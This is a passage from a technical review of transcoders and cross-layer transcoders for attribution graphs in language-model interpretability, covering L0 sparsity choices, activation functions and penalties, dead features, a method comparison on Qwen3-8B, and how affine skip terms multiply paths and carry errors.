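By this rule, the Haiku CLT, which has an L0 of 235, suits graphs that keep about 24 to 47 features per token, or 470 to 940 feature nodes for a twenty-token prompt. The tenfold reduction from Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning is at the upper end of the recommended range.

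Lindsey and colleagues report the pattern without explaining it, but each side has a plausible explanation. The training loss counts all reconstruction error equally, whether or not it matters for the next token, so a transcoder with very few active features has to use them on whatever makes up most of the MLP output, such as the formatting of the text. Pruning makes better choices about what to drop because it can select features by their effect on a particular output. A very dense transcoder, by contrast, probably spreads each piece of computation over many weak features, so a graph that keeps only a small part of them loses a lot of influence, even if it keeps the most influential ones.

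The rule is an estimate from one small model, and larger models may have a different best ratio. The main experiment used CLTs with a ReLU activation function and evaluated them by replacement score, which doesn't measure whether the features are easy to label. The general advice to leave much of the shrinking to pruning seems safer than the specific numbers, because there is a second reason for it.

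A researcher sets the L0 target when training a transcoder, and it applies to every text later studied with it. Raising the target afterwards requires more training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours to train on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. For the 9-billion version, with 5 million features, they estimate about 3,800 hours. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Finding a good L0 by trial and error multiplies the training time by the number of attempts.

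Pruning applies to one graph at a time, and anyone can redo it. If a path in the 55-node acronym graph stops at a gap, the reader can raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 and look for the missing link among 236 nodes. Each restored node has a label and incoming edges. If the path stops at a true error node, changing the threshold won't help, because the transcoder has no feature there to restore. The scores nevertheless count pruned features and reconstruction errors in the same way.

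Prompts also differ in how much detail their graphs need. The graph for a short factual question may be clear with thirty nodes, while a request in scrambled spelling may need every feature that the transcoder can find. Pruning can remove more nodes from the first graph and fewer from the second. Keeping this flexibility requires more computation, because a graph built at ten times the L0 takes about ten times as long to compute before pruning starts.

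### When the L0 target is too low

A low L0 reduces how much the features explain. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that it also makes the features themselves wrong. They studied sparse autoencoders, so their argument may not fully apply to transcoders.

The first experiments use artificial data, so the true features are known. The main example has 50 true features, each with its own direction, which switch on and off in correlated patterns with an average of 11 active at a time. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 correctly. One with an L0 of 5 mixed true features together in every feature it learned. One with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, although many were still correct.

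How the autoencoder mixes features depends on how they are correlated. In a smaller example with five true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the L0 to 1.8 when the true value was 2. When four of the features tended to occur with the fifth, the autoencoder added a bit of the fifth direction to each of the other four. When the four tended to occur without the fifth, it subtracted some of that direction. They started this autoencoder from the correct solution, so training had moved it away from there.

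The cause is the squared error. Suppose that concept A sometimes occurs alone and sometimes with concept B, and that only one feature may be active. A feature that points exactly along A reconstructs the first case perfectly and misses all of B in the second. If both concepts have strength 1, tilting the feature towards B by a small angle θ raises the error when A occurs alone from 0 to sin²θ, or about θ², and lowers the error when both occur from 1 to (cos θ − sin θ)², or about 1 − 2θ. For a small enough tilt, the gain is always larger than the loss. In an example from the paper, A occurs alone 40% of the time and with B another 40%. The correct feature has an average error of 0.4, and one that points halfway between A and B has an average error of 0.2.

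Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for a simple two-feature case that the correct solution isn't a local minimum when L0 is too low. In their example with 50 features and an L0 of 5, the autoencoder with the correct features had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained one with mixed features had 2.73. Someone choosing between them by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore pick the one with mixed features.

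We don't know the true features of real language models, so the evidence there is less direct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders at many L0 values on single layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They evaluated them on more than 100 tasks with sparse probing, which tests whether a handful of features is enough to classify texts by some property. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 and got worse below it. They conclude that most autoencoders in use are too sparse, since many of the public ones for large models have an L0 under 100.

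A transcoder's decoder vectors should also tilt towards mixtures, although this is an inference, since the experiments are all on autoencoders. The tilting argument requires a squared-error loss, a limit on the number of active features, and contributions that tend to occur together. Transcoders have the first two. The third holds if an MLP's output is a sum of separate contributions, which is the assumption behind using transcoders. The proof also assumes that each feature reads and writes along the same direction. Transcoder features don't, because their input and output vectors are different, but the tilting argument concerns only the direction that a feature writes.

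The figure of 200 does not carry over to transcoders, because an autoencoder on the residual stream has to describe everything that has accumulated there, while a transcoder describes what one MLP adds, which is presumably less. The comparison is even harder for a CLT. The CLT for the 18-layer model averages about five active features per layer, far below 200, but a late layer's reconstruction can draw on features from all earlier layers, up to the full total of 88. We can't tell from these numbers whether 88 is too low.

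If transcoders do behave this way, a sparse attribution graph could look small and complete while its labels were misleading, because mixed features lower FVU and may well raise the replacement score too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" feature that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" only because the two rarely occur together. In a graph, that feature might have an edge that weakens a later feature about wizards, and a reader would look for a connection that doesn't exist in the model.

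Sparsity pressure can also stop a feature from firing on some of the cases it should cover. Ameisen and colleagues mention a possible "U.S. cities" feature that doesn't fire for New York or Los Angeles because more specific features have taken over those cases. This lowers L0, since one feature is active where two would be accurate. A graph for a question about Chicago would then include a "U.S. cities" step that is missing from the graph for the same question about New York, although the model may have done the same thing in both.

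Pruning has neither problem, because it doesn't change the features' weights. If a transcoder is trained at an L0 of 150 and its graph is pruned to twenty features per token, the remaining features are still ones it learned at 150. Apart from any effect on replacement scores, this supports training at a higher L0 than the final graph needs.

The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders on their artificial data while gradually moving L0 to the correct value of 11. Those that started too high, at 20, ended up with the correct features, while those that started too low, at 2, still had many wrong ones at the end. Many transcoder recipes also start with a high L0 and lower it. Zhuo and colleagues, for instance, start with 3,600 active features per token over all layers and reduce the number to 360 over the first quarter of training.

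Comparing several training runs with different L0 values can show when L0 is too low. Mixed features share components, so their decoder vectors point in more similar directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the average similarity over all pairs of decoder vectors and look for the L0 below which it rises sharply. On the artificial data, the similarity was lowest at the true L0. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it stayed low and nearly constant over a wide range of L0 values, so they recommend the measure for ruling out values that are clearly wrong. The same calculation would work on a transcoder's decoder vectors.

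A high L0 can also degrade features. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, some autoencoder features seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, which suggests that the same L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others. The best L0 also depends on width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an autoencoder only 25 features for data with 50 true ones, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6. The 5 to 10 times rule is therefore harder to follow with a small transcoder, because even a moderately large target for the final graph could push the training L0 past the point where features start to degrade.

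## Activation functions and sparsity penalties

Some training methods let a researcher set L0 directly, while the others add a penalty to the loss, and the researcher learns the resulting L0 only at the end of the run. The method also affects how accurate the activations are, how many features go unused, and which layers contain the active features. Two transcoders with the same L0 can therefore leave different amounts of the computation to error nodes.

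### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The L1 penalty in the basic ReLU transcoder is λ times the sum of the activations, so training can lower the loss both by setting weak features to zero and by reducing the activations of strong ones. Researchers call the second effect shrinkage.

Suppose the MLP output contains s units of one feature's direction, and the feature's decoder vector has length 1. The part of the loss that depends on this feature is

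(s − a)² + λa

which is smallest at a = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. Every feature that stays on is too weak by λ/2.

In the earlier example of an MLP output with perpendicular contributions of lengths 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, keeping the three largest left 2 of 31 units unexplained, or 6%. An L1 penalty switches off the two smallest only if λ is at least 2. At λ = 2, the other three activations shrink from 4, 3 and 2 to 3, 2 and 1, and the unexplained part grows to 5 units, or 16%. The L0 is 3 in both cases, so the example illustrates Anthropic's point that reconstruction is less accurate "for a given level of sparsity" with an L1 penalty.

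In an attribution graph, an edge's strength is the source's activation times a fixed weight, so shrinking a feature's activation weakens all its outgoing edges. The missing amount goes to the error node at the same layer and token. Part of that error therefore lies in directions that the transcoder's active, labelled features already represent.

*Jumping Ahead* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper on sparse autoencoders, identifies false positives as another problem with ReLU. Suppose a feature's pre-activation (its value before the activation function) is 4 on relevant texts and 0.5 on many irrelevant ones. ReLU leaves both values unchanged, so the feature activates on the irrelevant texts too. Lowering the feature's bias by 0.5 removes these false positives but also reduces the 4 to 3.5.

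### Why a coefficient does not fix L0

With λ = 2, a feature stays on if its contribution is longer than 1. The number of features that pass depends on the layer. The same λ would keep all five features if another layer's contributions were twice as long (8, 6, 4, 2 and 2), and two if they were half as long.

Training recipes remove part of this problem by rescaling the activations first. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) do this in *Gemma Scope 2*, the report on Google's open sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, because raw activation sizes can vary by orders of magnitude between layers. Rescaling doesn't change how an output divides into strong and weak contributions, or remove the effect of other settings, such as the dictionary size that led Ameisen and colleagues to raise the coefficient on Haiku.

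The same L1 coefficient can produce very different sparsity across layers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) trained a per-layer transcoder with 4,096 features for each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B-chat. They used an L1 coefficient of 10⁻⁶ from layer 6 upwards, but L0 was 9.6 active features in layer 6 and 1,376 in layer 31. An attribution graph built from these transcoders would be nearly empty in the lower layers and unreadable near the output.

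### The tanh penalty

Shrinkage arises because the L1 penalty keeps growing with the activation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a replacement that levels off:

(A/B) tanh(B a)

For activations near zero, the penalty's slope is A, the same as for an L1 penalty with coefficient A. The slope drops quickly as activations grow, to 7% of A when B times the activation is 2 and to practically zero for strong activations. The penalty therefore pushes weak activations towards zero but barely shrinks strong ones.

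Autoencoders with this penalty did better on sparsity and on how much of the model's performance they preserved, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret. Many more of them fired very often, the most frequent on over 10% of tokens, and varying both parameters over a wide range didn't fix the problem. Anthropic had no solid explanation and set the approach aside. Such features are also a problem in attribution graphs, because a feature that fires on every tenth token will appear in almost every graph but give little information about the prompt.

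The tanh penalty came back a year later in combination with a different activation function. For their CLTs, Ameisen and colleagues use

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

where ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of all of feature i's decoder vectors taken together. Including it closes a loophole: otherwise training could halve an activation and double the decoder vector, which leaves the output unchanged but lowers the penalty. With c = 4, the value that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) recommends, a feature that writes with strength 0.1 costs 0.38λ, one with strength 0.5 costs 0.96λ, and anything above 1 costs practically λ. The penalty is therefore close to λ times the number of active features, but λ is still a price, and L0 is still whatever the run arrives at.

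### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives every feature its own threshold θ, which training adjusts:

a = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the pre-activation. In the false-positive example, a threshold of 1 sets the 0.5 to 0 and leaves the 4 unchanged. The threshold determines whether a feature is on but not how strong it is, so it can remove weak activations without shrinking strong ones.

A tiny change in the threshold θ almost never switches a feature on or off, so the gradient of L0 with respect to θ is zero nearly everywhere and can't be used to train the threshold. JumpReLU recipes replace this gradient with an estimate based on the tokens for which z falls within a narrow window around θ, a method called a straight-through estimator. The width of the window is a hyperparameter. *Jumping Ahead* uses these estimates only to train the thresholds, while Anthropic's 2025 recipe lets them affect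 all the transcoder's weights.

JumpReLU still needs a penalty to lower L0. *Jumping Ahead* penalises the number of active features directly, with λ‖a‖₀, and Anthropic uses the tanh penalty. With either penalty, a researcher who wants an L0 of 100 has to train with several coefficients and see which one comes closest.

The quadratic penalty in *Gemma Scope 2* contains the target itself:

λ · (2/L0*) · (‖a‖₀ − L0*)²

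where L0* is the desired number of active features. The penalty is lowest when the transcoder hits the target exactly. Its derivative gives the price of one more active feature:

4λ · (L0/L0* − 1)

The penalty added by one more active feature is large when L0 is far above the target and shrinks to zero as L0 approaches it, but the extra feature still reduces the reconstruction error. L0 therefore stops falling where these two effects balance, which is always above the target.

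Zhuo and colleagues had this problem with their JumpReLU baseline. They set λ to 5 and the target to 360 active features per token over all layers, but L0 stalled at 452. By the formula, the penalty for another active feature is 5.1 at an L0 of 452 but only 0.3 at 365. Raising λ would make L0 settle closer to 360, but they found that a large fraction of the features die if L0 falls too fast.

McDougall and colleagues also use JumpReLU's gradient estimates to penalize features that fire too often. A feature's frequency is its average contribution to L0, so they can add a second penalty on the most frequent features. In their autoencoders for the residual stream, an aggressive version of this penalty removed every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Features this frequent spoiled Anthropic's tanh experiments.

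### Dead features

A ReLU feature that is off for some token gets no gradient from that token, because a small change to its weights leaves its output at zero. If it is off for every token, its weights stop changing and it normally stays off for the rest of training. Anthropic traced one large group of almost unused features to the L1 penalty, which had pushed them towards zero before they learned a useful direction to write in.

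Dead features take up memory and training time but explain nothing. They are especially expensive in a CLT, because of its many decoder vectors.

Training recipes fight the problem in several ways:

- They start with many active features. Anthropic sets the initial biases so that about 10,000 features fire on each token.
- They raise the penalty slowly. Anthropic increases λ from zero over the entire run.
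- They add a small loss for features that don't fire, which pulls them back towards their thresholds. Anthropic calls it the pre-act loss.
- They train dead features on the remaining error. This auxiliary loss, known as AuxK, asks the dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed, which gives them a gradient again.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that the pre-act loss can give a "false illusion of improvement", since some of the features it keeps alive contribute little to the computation. So although a high share of dead features is a clear warning, a low share is only weak evidence of quality.

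Wagle and colleagues write that, with an L1 coefficient of 10⁻⁶, the Llama-2 transcoder for layer 0 collapsed to an L0 of 2.7, with 99.29% of its features dead. That leaves about 29 of 4,096 features to describe everything the first MLP does. The strength of an L1 coefficient depends on the scale of the reconstruction error, and 10⁻⁶ was far too strong for this layer. Layers 2 to 5 also collapsed.

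The paper's account of the repair is inconsistent. The text reports that setting the penalty to zero in these layers restored the features without harming reconstruction. But the accompanying table gives layer 0 an L0 of 2.5 with no dead features and layer 3 an FVU of 79%, and its note lists a coefficient of 10⁻⁶ for all the Llama layers. Too strong a penalty plausibly caused the collapse, but the paper needs better evidence that removing the penalty fixed it.

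The layer 0 transcoder in the table has an FVU of only 2.5%. If this is the collapsed transcoder, its FVU would not have revealed the collapse, and someone who looked only at FVU would have built graphs with it.

### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK needs no sparsity penalty. It keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is k by construction. Because no penalty reduces the remaining activations, there is no shrinkage.

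The direct extension of TopK to a CLT, which Zhuo and colleagues call Per-Layer TopK, keeps k features in every layer for every token, however hard that token or layer is to reconstruct. Features that never make it into the top k can also die, although AuxK deals with this fairly well.

Attribution graphs also omit part of what determines whether a TopK feature is active. A feature's incoming edges add up to its pre-activation, which alone determines whether the feature is active with ReLU or JumpReLU. With TopK, this also depends on how strong the other features are, so a feature can turn off because another one grew stronger, and no edge in the graph represents this.

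BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens. With 1,000 tokens and k = 10, it keeps the 10,000 largest activations, so hard tokens can have more than ten and easy ones fewer. Zhuo and colleagues extend it to CLTs by also pooling activations across all layers, which gives Cross-Layer BatchTopK.

Selecting activations across a large mixed batch works in training, but a person who wants a graph for one prompt doesn't have such a batch. The usual solution is to give each feature a fixed threshold after training, by averaging the feature's smallest surviving activation from each of many training batches. Zhuo and colleagues found that this average is too high, especially for rare features. Suppose the cutoff in a typical batch is 1, and a rare feature appears in only one batch, with activations of 5 and 6. Its threshold becomes 5, which removes a later activation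 of 2 that would have survived in a typical batch.

This is why L0 fell from 360 in training to 289 in use. FVU rose from 26.98% to 29.04%. By their fitted power law for k, using fewer features would by itself raise FVU by about 0.8 points, so the remaining 1.2 or so probably come from dropping the wrong activations.

### Cross-Layer TopK

Zhuo and colleagues propose a budget that covers all layers but only one token. Cross-Layer TopK scores each feature by its activation times the combined length of its decoder vectors,

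score = max(z, 0) · ‖all decoder vectors of the feature‖

and keeps the 360 highest scores among the 1.2 million features. Each token gets exactly 360 active features, and no one has to estimate thresholds afterwards. The fixed number also simplifies the computation, because the decoder has to process only those 360 features. In their setup on 128 GPUs, this and a different way of dividing the work between the processors cut the time per training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds.

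When features are selected over all layers together, whether a feature in layer 3 is active can depend on the scores in layer 30. An attribution graph can still be computed, because every layer's input comes from a run of the original model, so all the scores are known. The uncorrected replacement model is harder to run, because the input to layer 30 depends on which features were active in layer 3.

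### Four methods on the same model

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues compared the four methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, with 32,768 features per layer and 3.2 billion training tokens for each CLT. L0 is the average over all 36 layers together. The BatchTopK figures are for the version with fixed thresholds, except for the dead-feature count, which was taken during training.

| Method | L0 | FVU | Dead features | Replacement score | Completeness score |
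|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, quadratic penalty | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 3.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK scores best in every column that measures quality. JumpReLU has the worst FVU by a clear margin, although it uses the most features.

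Dead features explain some of JumpReLU's error, since 41.2% of its features are dead and only about 19,300 per layer are live. As a rough estimate, the power laws from the same paper predict an FVU of about 26.3% for a Cross-Layer TopK transcoder with an L0 of 452, and about 28.6% if it is narrowed to 19,300 features per layer. JumpReLU's measured FVU is 32.17%, so on this estimate dead features account for around 40% of the gap between 26.3% and 32.17%. The rest must have another cause, perhaps the quality of the surviving features.

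JumpReLU still comes second on replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger budget offering more readable paths. The score's use of absolute values probably helps too. Suppose a node receives +4 from features and +1 from an error node, so errors make up 20% of its input. If more features are active and their edges are +5 and −1, they still add up to +4, but the score counts them as 6, and the error's share drops to 14%. Opposing errors don't raise the error's share in the same way, because they cancel inside the single error node.

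JumpReLU's second-place score of 0.589 is only 0.012 above the two methods behind it, and with 100 prompts the order of these three could easily be chance. JumpReLU also produces larger graphs, with about 9,000 feature nodes for a twenty-token prompt, compared with 7,200 for Cross-Layer TopK and 5,800 for BatchTopK. BatchTopK matches Per-Layer TopK's replacement score with a fifth fewer nodes, so it is arguably the better of the two for someone who has to read the graph.

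Cross-Layer TopK has the same L0 as Per-Layer TopK and improves FVU by only 0.6 points, but it lowers the error-node share by almost a tenth, from 0.423 to 0.383. The share of each node's input that comes directly from errors drops from 10.6% to 9.8%, and this difference adds up over the backward walk. Both sets of scores imply a walk of about four steps, so path length doesn't explain the lower error-node share.

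### Which layers get the features

The two methods differ only in where they put their active features. Per-Layer TopK uses ten in every layer. Cross-Layer TopK gives 12 to 14 features to most of layers 10 to 22, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16, and fewer to the layers at the end of the model, with 0.9 in layer 36. Between layers 5 and 27, the number of features it gives a layer has a correlation of 0.85 with Per-Layer TopK's reconstruction error there.

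The middle layers need more features because ten leave so much variance unexplained there. An eleventh feature helps little in a layer with an FVU of 5%, but a layer at 40% has much more error left to remove.

Early layers do not follow this pattern. For example, layer 3 has a low FVU but gets 13.8 features. In a CLT, a feature in layer 3 can write to 34 layers, so one active feature can reduce the error in many places. The same effect gives the last layers fewer features, because the CLT can partly build their outputs from earlier ones.

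With this reallocation, Cross-Layer TopK reconstructs the first 27 of the 36 layers better than Per-Layer TopK does, but the last nine worse. The largest gain is 2.0 points, in layer 1, and the largest loss is 2.2 points, in layer 35. Layers 15 to 19 improve by 1.3 to 1.6 points but still have very high error.

JumpReLU can also distribute features unevenly across layers, and its distribution varies much more than Cross-Layer TopK's, from 1.35 features in one layer to 28.5 in another. Both peak in the same layer, where JumpReLU uses twice as many features but still has worse reconstruction. Its reconstruction is worse in every other layer too, so the allocation doesn't explain the difference.

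Google DeepMind researchers report a somewhat different profile for their own CLTs in an appendix to the review by Lindsey and colleagues. The number of active features per layer generally rises through the model, then drops sharply in the last few layers. Both profiles have few active features in the final layers, but they differ in the middle layers, so copying a fixed allocation from one model to another could be a mistake.

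### Why JumpReLU did better on GPT-2

Lindsey and colleagues reached a different conclusion about JumpReLU. They trained CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 at a range of sparsities and compared replacement scores. At those sparsities, JumpReLU was the best activation function for CLTs, slightly ahead of ReLU. For PLTs, JumpReLU and TopK were about equal. On Llama 3.2 1B, all three activation functions performed similarly.

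They also found JumpReLU and ReLU harder to train. The penalty coefficient, the constant inside the tanh and the learning rate all affect one another, and bad combinations produce many dead features and poor results. They call TopK and its variants a solid alternative because a researcher can set L0 directly and has less to tune.

Ameisen and colleagues also favoured JumpReLU. They found that, with a tanh penalty, it had modestly lower error than the alternatives at a given L0, though they suspected other choices could do about as well. McDougall and colleagues chose it for *Gemma Scope 2* as a slight improvement over other approaches.

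The penalty is an obvious possible cause of the difference. JumpReLU had a tanh penalty on GPT-2 and a quadratic penalty on Qwen3, and only the quadratic one weakens as L0 approaches a target. This weakening explains why L0 stalled at 452 on Qwen3, but not why the error was so high at that L0.

Tuning could matter more. The JumpReLU baseline on Qwen3 combines the quadratic penalty from *Gemma Scope 2* with Anthropic's pre-act loss, but follows neither method in full. Zhuo and colleagues raised λ to its final value over the first quarter of training, whereas Anthropic raises it over the whole run. McDougall and colleagues initialized their CLTs from trained single-layer transcoders. Zhuo and colleagues say that a fast drop in L0 kills features, so raising λ more slowly might have saved many of the 41.2% that died.

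*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a LessWrong post, describes a similar experience with sparse autoencoders. Its author had trouble with Google DeepMind's original version of JumpReLU and suspects that such trouble is why few practitioners use it. The post recommends Anthropic's training method to anyone who has given up on JumpReLU. If the training method matters this much, results for JumpReLU trained one way may not hold when it is trained another way.

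The two studies also compare methods differently. Lindsey and colleagues trained each type at many sparsities, so they could compare whole curves, while Zhuo and colleagues report one JumpReLU transcoder, at an L0 that none of the others share.

The models also differ. With 32,768 features per layer, the transcoders have about 43 features per residual stream dimension in GPT-2 (12 layers, 768 dimensions) and eight in Qwen3-8B (36 layers, 4,096 dimensions). The GPT-2 transcoders were trained on 100 million tokens, about a thirtieth as many as the Qwen3 transcoders. TopK may do better in large models with relatively small dictionaries, and neither study rules this out.

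A fair test would train JumpReLU on Qwen3 with the full Anthropic recipe at several sparsity coefficients, then compare its replacement scores with Cross-Layer TopK's at equal L0. That would take a lot of compute. A research group with enough compute for only one or two CLT runs has good reason to prefer TopK, which reaches its target L0 on the first attempt, even if a well-tuned JumpReLU would turn out slightly better.

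## What an affine skip term does inside a graph

The transcoders compared so far build their whole output from a limited number of active features. A skip transcoder has a second source of output that doesn't count towards the limit. It multiplies the MLP's input by a matrix, W_skip, and adds the result to what the features write:

ŷ = W_dec a + b_dec + W_skip x

W_skip has one row and one column for each dimension of the residual stream, and it acts the same way on every token. Because L0 counts only features, the matrix can lower reconstruction error without raising L0 or adding feature nodes to the graph. But it also adds paths between nodes that no feature describes, and these paths can carry errors as well as features' contributions.

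### Reasons for a linear term

An MLP is nonlinear, but some of what it does may be close to linear. McDougall and colleagues, who trained skip transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, take this idea from Dunefsky and colleagues.

A few active features are badly suited to linear work. As long as the same k ReLU features stay on, each activation is the dot product of an encoder vector with x, plus a constant. The features' joint output then depends on x through the matrix

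W_dec,S W_enc,S

where S is the set of active features. The rank of this matrix is at most k, so the output responds to changes in x along at most k directions. In GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, 32 active features ignore at least 736 of them. Another token activates other features, so the transcoder covers more directions over a whole text, but the limit applies at every token.

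Suppose an MLP added a tenth of its input back to the residual stream. Thirty-two features could reproduce this only for inputs that lie along their directions, while W_skip = 0.1 I would reproduce it exactly. The matrix also adds few parameters. For GPT-2 it has about 590,000 per layer, as many as 384 features, or about 1% of a transcoder with 32,768 features.

McDougall and colleagues also consider cross-layer superposition, in which features in several layers each hold part of one underlying concept. If an MLP mostly passes on or rotates something that an earlier layer wrote, a plain PLT needs another feature to represent it, and the graph gains a link like those in the seven-step Copenhagen chain. They argue that a learned linear map models this "linear carry-through" more faithfully. The decoder can then mainly represent new or nonlinear structure, which makes attributions cleaner.

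*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) uses the same equation for the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with 32 active features per token. The paper includes the skip term because it improves the approximation "at no cost to interpretability scores". Those scores rate explanations of single features, so they don't cover the skip matrix. W_dec and W_skip both start at zero, and the loss is the squared error alone. Since nothing penalises W_skip, training can use it for any part of the output where doing so lowers the error.

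There is some direct evidence that MLPs have a linear part. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the k strongest neurons of each MLP and trained a matrix to correct the resulting output. Adding W_skip x to the correction lowered FVU further in every model and at every k they tested. They used no transcoder features, so the benefit of a linear term doesn't depend on transcoder training.

A good linear fit is weak evidence that the MLP computes something linear. For example, if the input z to a single ReLU follows a standard normal distribution, the best linear fit, z/2 plus a constant, explains 73% of the output's variance, even though the function has a sharp corner. The remainder is |z|/2 plus a constant. A plain transcoder needs one feature to copy this ReLU, active when z is positive. Once the skip term supplies z/2, the transcoder needs two features, one for each sign of z, or it leaves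 an error on tokens where the original neuron was off. A linear fit would capture rare concepts much less well than this example suggests. But a skip term can change which features a transcoder learns, as well as reduce the number it needs.

### From one path to 512

To see what W_skip does to the edges, leave attention and normalisation aside for a moment and write x_ℓ for the input to the MLP in layer ℓ. The residual stream then develops as

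x_(ℓ+1) = (I + W_skip^ℓ) x_ℓ + W_dec^ℓ a^ℓ + b_dec^ℓ + error^ℓ

Whatever is in the stream when it reaches layer ℓ comes out multiplied by I + W_skip^ℓ. The identity matrix I stands for the part that goes around the MLP, and W_skip^ℓ for the part that goes through the skip term. A feature in layer s with decoder vector d therefore affects a feature in layer t with encoder vector e by

edge = activation × e · (I + W_skip^(t−1)) … (I + W_skip^(s+1)) d

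In a plain PLT every W_skip is zero, and the formula shrinks to the activation times the dot product of e and d. With one layer in between, the edge has two terms, e · d and e · W_skip d. With two layers the product has four terms:

(I + W₂)(I + W₁) = I + W₁ + W₂ + W₂W₁

With affine skip terms, each additional layer between two features doubles the number of linear paths between them. A feature in layer 5 and one in layer 15 have nine layers between them, so 2⁹ = 512 linear paths connect them, compared with one in a plain PLT.

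If each of the nine matrices multiplied every vector by 0.2, the edge would be 1.2⁹ ≈ 5.2 times as strong as in a plain PLT with the same two features. The straight path supplies 1 of this, the nine paths through a single skip term supply 1.8, and the other 502 paths together supply about 2.4. If each matrix multiplied every vector by −0.2 instead, the edge would be only 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13 times as strong. Real matrices act differently on different directions, so one feature's edges could grow while another's shrink.

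The number of paths still doubles at each MLP when attention is included, because a path through the frozen attention heads can either use the MLP's skip term or bypass it. Normalisation matters a little more. W_skip acts on the residual stream after it is divided by the normalisation factor, so each layer's frozen factor scales its skip paths on a given prompt. The relative contributions of the paths behind an edge can therefore change between prompts even when the matrices stay the same.

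If the graph draws all 512 paths as one edge, the reader sees a single number.

### Effective decoders

The same formula can be read as a statement about what each feature writes. In the first layer after s, the skip term takes the feature's contribution to the stream and adds W_skip^(s+1) d, times the activation, to that layer's MLP output. In a later layer t it adds

W_skip^t (I + W_skip^(t−1)) … (I + W_skip^(s+1)) d

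times the activation. Lindsey and colleagues call these vectors "effective decoders" and describe a PLT with skip terms as inducing an "effective CLT". In the example with 0.2, a decoder vector of length 1 has effective decoders of length 0.2, 0.24 and 0.288 in the next three layers. Adding them to the original gives 1.728, which is 1.2³.

In a true CLT, a feature's decoders for later layers are free parameters. With 32,768 features per layer, a CLT for GPT-2 has about 1.66 billion more decoder parameters than a set of PLTs, while twelve skip matrices add about 7 million. The skip matrices need fewer parameters because all features that write to the residual stream pass through the same matrix in each layer. Two features with nearly the same decoder vector must therefore have nearly the same effective decoders, whereas a CLT can give one of them a strong effect in layer 10 and the other none.

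W_skip also multiplies everything in the residual stream, including token embeddings, attention outputs, biases and the errors of earlier layers, whereas CLT decoders carry only the activations of labelled features. McDougall and colleagues combined the two designs in some of their CLTs by adding a skip term from each layer's MLP input to the same layer's MLP output. Features then have both learned and effective decoders, and errors also have effective decoders.

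### How errors use the same routes

An error vector from layer s enters the residual stream exactly as a decoder vector does, so its edges contain the same product of matrices. In a plain PLT or a CLT, it can reach a later feature directly only through the residual stream and attention. Skip terms add the other 511 routes.

The original model has something similar, because its MLPs receive the full residual stream, including whatever the earlier transcoder missed. In a plain PLT, any linear response of a later MLP to that missed part ends up in the later layer's error node, unless a feature represents it. With a skip term, the response is traced back to the earlier error node instead. The response is unexplained in both graphs, so passing on an error this way doesn't by itself raise the error-node share.

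Amplification by skip terms doesn't necessarily raise the error share. If a layer's features supply 90% of some input and its error node 10%, and the skip terms triple both, the shares stay the same. The error share rises when the skip matrices amplify errors more than readable contributions, or when the skip term replaces contributions from features whose own input contained less error.

Invented numbers can illustrate the second case. Suppose an MLP contributes 4 units, all of the same sign, to a later node. A plain transcoder reconstructs 3.4 units from features and leaves 0.6 as new error. Earlier errors supply 10% of the input to those features. In a skip transcoder, the skip term contributes 3.0 units and the features contribute 0.7, leaving 0.3 as new error. The skip term takes the whole residual stream as input, and 25% of what it passes on comes from earlier errors.

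| Part of the output | Plain: units | Plain: from errors | Skip: units | Skip: from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip term | – | – | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Features | 3.4 | 0.34 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| New error | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Total | 4.0 | 0.94 | 4.0 | 1.12 |

The error-node share is 0.94/4 = 0.235 with the plain transcoder and 1.12/4 = 0.28 with the skip transcoder. The skip transcoder halves the local error, which cuts this layer's squared error by three quarters, but a larger share of the output comes from errors.

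The skip transcoder comes out ahead only if errors make up less than 19% of the skip term's input, since 3.0 × 0.19 + 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.94. In general, the break-even point is

q + (Δ/s) × (1 − q)

where q is the errors' share of the features' input, Δ the reduction in new error, and s the size of the skip term's contribution. Here that is 0.10 + (0.3/3.0) × 0.90 = 0.19. If a skip term of only 1.0 unit achieved the same reduction of 0.3, the break-even point would be 37%. A small skip term that removes a lot of error is therefore much safer than a large one that mostly replaces features. Ordinary training doesn't favour the small one. Features are scarce under an L0 limit and the matrix is free, so the loss has no reason to keep it small.

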